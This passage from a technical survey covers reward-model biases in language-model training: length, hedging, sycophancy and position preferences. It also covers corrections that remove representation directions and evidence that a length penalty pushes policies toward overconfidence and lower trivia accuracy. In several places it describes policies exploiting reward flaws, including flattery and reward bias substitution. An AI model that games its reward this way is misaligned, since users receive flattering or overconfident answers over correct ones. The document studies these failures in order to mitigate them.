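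Explicit rewards are still sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models lost much of their accuracy after small changes that preserved an answer's meaning or the correct ranking, and sometimes did worse than chance. Training the models to give similar scores to paraphrases made them more robust to other kinds of change as well.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A generative reward model reads the prompt and answer, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" In the version Razin and colleagues tested, the reward is the probability of "Yes". Training raises this probability for preferred answers and raises the probability of "No" for rejected ones.

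The answer's own words are now part of the input, and training always changes the probabilities of the same two tokens, "Yes" and "No". With fixed representations, how much one training step changes the reward of another answer therefore depends mainly on how similar their representations are, as in an explicit model. Generative models also ranked the paraphrases in the controlled test perfectly, and their results in the table are much closer to those of explicit models than to those of implicit ones. But they used a different loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the reward is read.

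Other generative models compare several answers at once. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models clearly outperform explicit ones at ranking when both learn from the same preferences, but that most of this advantage disappears in reinforcement learning. *RRC* argues that this happens because generative models usually learn to compare answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each one. The probability of a verdict such as "Yes" can serve only as a makeshift score.

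The reward also depends on which question the model is asked. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on prompts that each called for one of four styles of answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the better of two answers 66.8% of the time when used as a verifier, 58.2% when it judged answers as a list, and 43.8% when it rated them one at a time. The last figure is below 50% probably because many ratings were tied, and the test counts a tie as an error. Zhou and Li also found that generative models tended to trade accuracy against consistency, which here means giving the same ranking when the prompt is reworded. Models that output a score directly balanced the two better.

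*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the endogenous reward, a method that needs no comparisons. It assumes that near-optimal experts wrote the text a language model learned from, and treats the model's score for each next token as the return an expert would expect from choosing it. Subtracting the value of the position after the token from this score gives the token's reward.

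This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to text, and it has a familiar ambiguity. Adding the same number to all the scores at one position changes the rewards by potential shaping but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without discounting, the total reward ranks complete answers to one prompt by their probability under the language model, and these changes do not affect that ranking. The method therefore works only to the extent that expert-like text is good text. The Qwen model scored 61.3% in Zhou and Li's test when they read its reward this way.

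### When the policy cannot express the reward

Reading the reward from the policy can cause errors even with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that DPO's derivation assumes the policy can assign any probability to any answer. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some implicit rewards. DPO picks the one that best fits the comparisons, and the result depends on which pairs people compared most often.

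In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Suppose τ is 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by τθ, so DPO matches the true difference of 1 by setting θ to 0.1. This makes A more likely but makes B, the best answer, the least likely. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97.

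An explicit reward model that can score each answer separately would recover the correct differences from the same unlimited data. Reinforcement learning with the same policy would then set θ to about −0.05, which makes B the most likely answer and raises the average reward to about 2.02.

DPO can also have the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can express the best behaviour but the reward model cannot express the true reward. In Zhou and Li's test, however, the explicit reward model did better, scoring 62.7% against 55.4% for a DPO one built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

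### Training the same formula differently

Some weaknesses of implicit rewards come from how models are trained rather than from the log ratio. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to find the mistake in mathematical reasoning. An implicit reward for a complete answer is a sum over its tokens, so it can be split into a reward for each step, but the usual training constrains only the total. If a three-step solution should have a reward of 3, step rewards of 5, −1 and −1 fit as well as 1, 1 and 1.

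Gao and colleagues kept the log ratio but trained it on every partial solution, labeled by whether the solution eventually reached the correct answer. They averaged the log ratio over the tokens so far, so that longer partial solutions would not get larger scores just for being longer. They tested the models on reasoning in a different format from the training data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for finding errors.

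| Training method | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 8B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit, labels for complete solutions | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Implicit, labels for every partial solution | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Explicit, a score for every token | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |

With the new training target, implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones. The change made much less difference when the models only had to choose among complete solutions in the training format. On that task, average accuracy rose from 26.3% with DPO to 28.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and from 46.7% to 46.8% for the largest. A developer who tested only that task would have seen almost no difference between the 8-billion-parameter versions.

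## Correcting known biases in language reward models

If developers discover that a reward model favours long answers, they can subtract the part of the reward that depends on length. This sometimes works, but it can also make the reward model score long answers too low, or lead the policy to exploit a different feature. The usual tests of reward models do not show which of these has happened.

### Biases in recent reward models

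*One Bias After Another* measures several biases in five reward models. Four are recent models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama or Qwen. The fifth is older and built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model.

To test for length bias, the researchers took school mathematics problems and generated a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a verbose rewrite of the correct one. The rewrites averaged 477 words, against 171 for the originals. A reward model without length bias should rank each correct version above the incorrect solution equally often. The DeBERTa model ranked the concise version above the incorrect solution 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the verbose version 83.7% of the time. The newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI ranked the concise version above the incorrect solution 81.2% of the time and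 the verbose version only 56.2%. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models also favoured confident wording. When the researchers began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the share that scored higher than a plainly stated wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

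Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each reward model, the researchers selected questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

When a prompt listed several options, the reward models' accuracy also depended on where the correct one appeared. The newer models tended to favour the first option, and the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last. Rewards also varied with writing style. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured the style of one Qwen model, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

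### Biases from people and biases from training

Some of these biases begin with the people who label the data, and different groups may have different biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that tested the rule "prefer the neutral answer to the informative one". The rule matched 58.0% of people's choices on the relevant part of the PRISM dataset, but 40.8% on the relevant part of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers.

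Human labels cannot explain every bias. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, optimisation sharply increased the use of lists although annotators had shown no clear preference for them. The learner also appears to contribute to sycophancy. The three Skywork-V2 models in the sycophancy results share a training pipeline but favoured the user's wrong answer at different rates: 24% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, 31% for a Llama of the same size and 43% for a much smaller Qwen. The base model or its size probably accounts for these differences.

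Optimisation can also amplify a small bias that the reward model has learned accurately. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the longer answer a reward that is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often and the drift penalty has strength τ = 0.1, the best policy writes long answers e^(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as often as short ones, so about 88% of its answers are long.

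Removing every effect of length would be a mistake, because length is only partly a spurious sign of quality. A thorough answer needs more words than a superficial one, and so does an answer that explains what is uncertain. *One Bias After Another* therefore allows rewards to correlate with length, provided that verbosity alone does not make a reward model favour an incorrect answer over a correct one.

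Longer responses can even be more honest. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length might therefore encourage flattery, at least in conversations like these.

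### Removing a direction from the representation

*One Bias After Another* also tests a simple correction that requires no retraining. For length, the researchers average the network's final representation over verbose solutions, do the same for concise solutions to the same problems, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each answer's representation h that lies along this direction:

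h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α is the strength of the correction, normally 1.

For example, suppose p = (0.6, 0.8), a concise answer has the representation (2, 1), and its verbose version has (2.6, 1.8). If the reward is the sum of the two numbers in the representation, the answers score 3 and 4.4. The values of p · h are 2 and 3, so the correction turns both representations into (0.8, −0.6), and both answers score 0.2.

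The correction worked well for length bias in most of the reward models. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
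| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The same procedure reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero, without simply making the reward models favour hedged answers. On one set of factual questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version in 98.8% of cases where the answer was within its knowledge and 87.2% where it was not. After the correction, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so its preference for confident wording depended much more on its knowledge. Results for the order of options were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa but did not improve for the Llama-based Skywork model.

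A direction can contain useful information as well as bias. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and the model's accuracy. For the larger Qwen model, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength correction left it unchanged. Developers therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model, using examples with known answers.

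The length correction also slightly raised the average share of correct choices, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the reward models chose the best of 64 new answers to each mathematics problem.

### Biases that persist

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers calculated a direction for agreement with the user and removed it in the same way. On one collection of reasoning tasks, the larger Qwen model then switched to a user's wrong answer 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it also accepted the user's answer less often, 16.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. On mathematics, the correction increased how often the AllenAI model agreed with users' wrong answers, from 75.6% to 88.7%.

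This makes sense because a user's opinion is often evidence about the answer, so a reward model should give it some weight but not too much. Removing one direction cannot distinguish justified from unjustified agreement unless the network represents them differently. To check whether it does, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the representations and measured the probability that a classifier would score a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was at least 0.996 for long and short answers in the four newer models, but ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 for agreement with right and wrong users across all five models.

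*One Bias After Another* also classifies sensitivity to writing style as resistant to correction, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paper reports no attempt to correct the rewards for style. In the classifier test, removing a single direction brought the separation between styles close to chance in four of the five reward models, much as it did for length.

### From length to confidence

Even a correction that removes its target may change other behaviour once developers train a policy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from the Llama-based Skywork model, minus a length penalty:

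reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

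Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, trained policies had about the same confidence and trivia accuracy as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline. Sycophancy did not change significantly, contrary to what one might expect from the Reddit results.

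Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model treats the lack of hedging as confidence. This fits the bias against hedged answers reported in *One Bias After Another*. But the rise in stated confidence was small, and it does not explain why the policy gave fewer correct answers. Shorter responses may also have left less room to recall facts or consider alternatives. The experiment shows that the penalty had harmful side effects, but not that a shift towards confidence caused all of them.

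### A two-feature example

A simplified version of the mathematics in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how removing a reward for length can make answers more confident. Length and confidence are measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average and assumed to follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The learned reward is length plus confidence, and the drift penalty has strength τ = 1.

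For a bell curve and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, optimisation shifts the average without changing the curve's shape. The average of feature j moves by

(1/τ) Σ ρ_jk w_k,

where w_k is the weight of feature k in the reward, ρ_jk is its correlation with feature j, and the sum runs over all features. A feature's correlation with itself is 1.

| Reward | Average length | Average confidence |
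|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the length term makes answers shorter, as intended, but doubles the shift towards confidence. The weight on confidence has not changed, but the reward for length had been reducing confidence by favouring long answers, in which the model tends to hedge. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 instead, the same correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

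Now suppose the reward also includes accuracy with a weight of 1, and that people care only about accuracy. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with length and none with confidence, its average shift is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 before the correction and 1 afterwards. The developers have made the answers worse by removing a spurious term from the reward.

### Adding assumptions about causes

Some researchers try to correct for several spurious features at once. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a set of hidden factors generates each prompt and answer. They train a network to separate the spurious factors from the rest, then train the reward model only on the rest. Two theorems give conditions under which unlimited data would determine the non-spurious part, up to a reversible change in how the network encodes it.

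One theorem applies when developers can measure the unwanted feature, or a stand-in for it, such as length. It defines the non-spurious part as the largest set of factors that are statistically independent of this measurement. The theorem requires the text to fully determine the hidden factors. The spurious factors must also vary enough with the measurement that any event that depends on them is more probable at one value of the measurement than at another.

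Nobody can check these conditions directly, because the hidden factors are unobserved. Developers can test whether the learned representation is independent of length, but not whether it has kept everything else that matters. The definition also causes a problem when length is partly informative about quality. If thorough answers are usually longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the method assigns it to the spurious part and excludes it from the reward model's input.

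The other theorem requires several labellers but no measurement of the unwanted feature. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise, and that both the factors and the labellers' weights vary enough. Under these conditions, the data determine the factors that all labellers share. These are the right factors if every labeller responds to everything that is truly valuable and no spurious factor influences all of them.

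For example, if one labeller responds to accuracy and length and another to accuracy and flattery, the method keeps accuracy because they share it. If both also like confident wording, it keeps that too. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor common to all labellers would look the same as a genuine one. The method could also treat a genuine factor as spurious, such as information about financial aid if only the poorer students valued it. Checking the conditions requires knowing which influences on the labellers reflect what they value. Interviews or controlled comparisons could provide some evidence of this, but the original labels cannot.

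The experiments used the version with a known measurement. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data, then made the phrase a less reliable sign of the preferred answer in testing. The new method's accuracy in the worst test condition was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. That is still low for a choice between two answers. The researchers had also added the bias themselves, so they knew what to measure.

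### Adding information with two thresholds

Another approach is to collect a different kind of data. The anchor method of Fang and colleagues does not target length or sycophancy, but it shows how new information can resolve an ambiguity that comparisons leave open. Like distributional preference learning, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The paper's first proposition states the ambiguity described earlier, that comparisons cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every mean, or whether every mean and standard deviation has been multiplied by the same positive number.

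The second proposition states that two fixed thresholds, t₁ and t₂, remove both ambiguities. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that an answer's value exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points below which a standard normal variable falls with those probabilities. Then

z₁ = (μ − t₁)/s and z₂ = (μ − t₂)/s.

These are two equations with two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives

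s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose B has a mean of 0 under two possible reward functions. In the first, A has a mean of 1 and both answers have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, A has a mean of 10 and both answers have a standard deviation of 10. The thresholds are 0 and 2.

| What people judge | A's mean 1, standard deviations 1 | A's mean 10, standard deviations 10 |
|---|---|---|
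| A is better than B | 76% | 76% |
| A exceeds 0 | 84% | 84% |
| A exceeds 2 | 16% | 79% |

Neither the comparison nor the threshold at 0 can distinguish the two reward functions. A single threshold fixes the level of the rewards, but scaling all their distances from it by the same factor doesn't change what people report. With the threshold at 2, the formula gives s = 2/(1 − (−1)) = 1 for the first reward function and s = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 for the second.

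The thresholds need to be far enough apart. If sampling error lowered the 79% to 77%, the second standard deviation would come out as 7.7 instead of 10.

The method still assumes that values follow a bell curve and that judges apply the same two standards to every answer. Developers can test at least the first assumption by adding a third threshold. At a threshold of 1, for example, the first reward function predicts that A will pass 50% of the time. Developers can't check the hidden factors in the causal method as directly.

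Fixing the scale does not remove a bias shared by the models that supplied the threshold labels. If those models prefer long answers, the new reward could inherit that preference. To correct a length bias, developers need information about length, such as the concise and verbose solutions to the same problem in *One Bias After Another*.

### What accuracy and benchmarks reveal

Reward models can score well on benchmarks and still have serious biases. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* appeared, with an accuracy of 89.4% in the researchers' test. Yet on multiple-choice mathematics, it scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly only 0.7% of the time. Removing the directions for length, hedging and position lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This small drop suggests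 that the correction had few side effects, but it also means that the benchmark scores barely reflected biases that were obvious in the targeted tests.

Larger benchmarks would not fully solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. Their proof varies the reference model while keeping the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed. In the three-feature example, for instance, removing the length term changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length.

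| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more overconfidence |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

These correlations describe the reference model's answers, so a benchmark made from other answers gives the same result in all four cases.

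Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of reward differences. If a correction halves every difference, the rankings stay the same but the policy changes. With τ = 0.5, an answer whose reward was originally 1 higher than that of an equally common alternative becomes 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, instead of 7.4 times.

A third problem arises when developers pool answers to different prompts. Both papers re-examined a correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that adjusts rewards according to overall length. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of answers, but the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt. The second measure is more relevant because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered the AllenAI model's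 accuracy in choosing the best of 64 answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Developers can learn more by using the reward to train a policy briefly, or to select the best of many answers, with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this test, and they recommend comparing the results on true quality and on other suspect features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements separate the four outcomes, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated reference models.

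Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction and found that none reported all the necessary evidence. Five showed lower true quality in at least one setting, although for two of the five this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods. Another twelve reported better results from the policy but did not track the other features it might have exploited.

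Even the recommended test covers only the features that developers think to measure. It also requires a separate way to judge quality. Trivia questions have known answers, but requests for advice or essays usually do not, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases may approve of the same mistakes.
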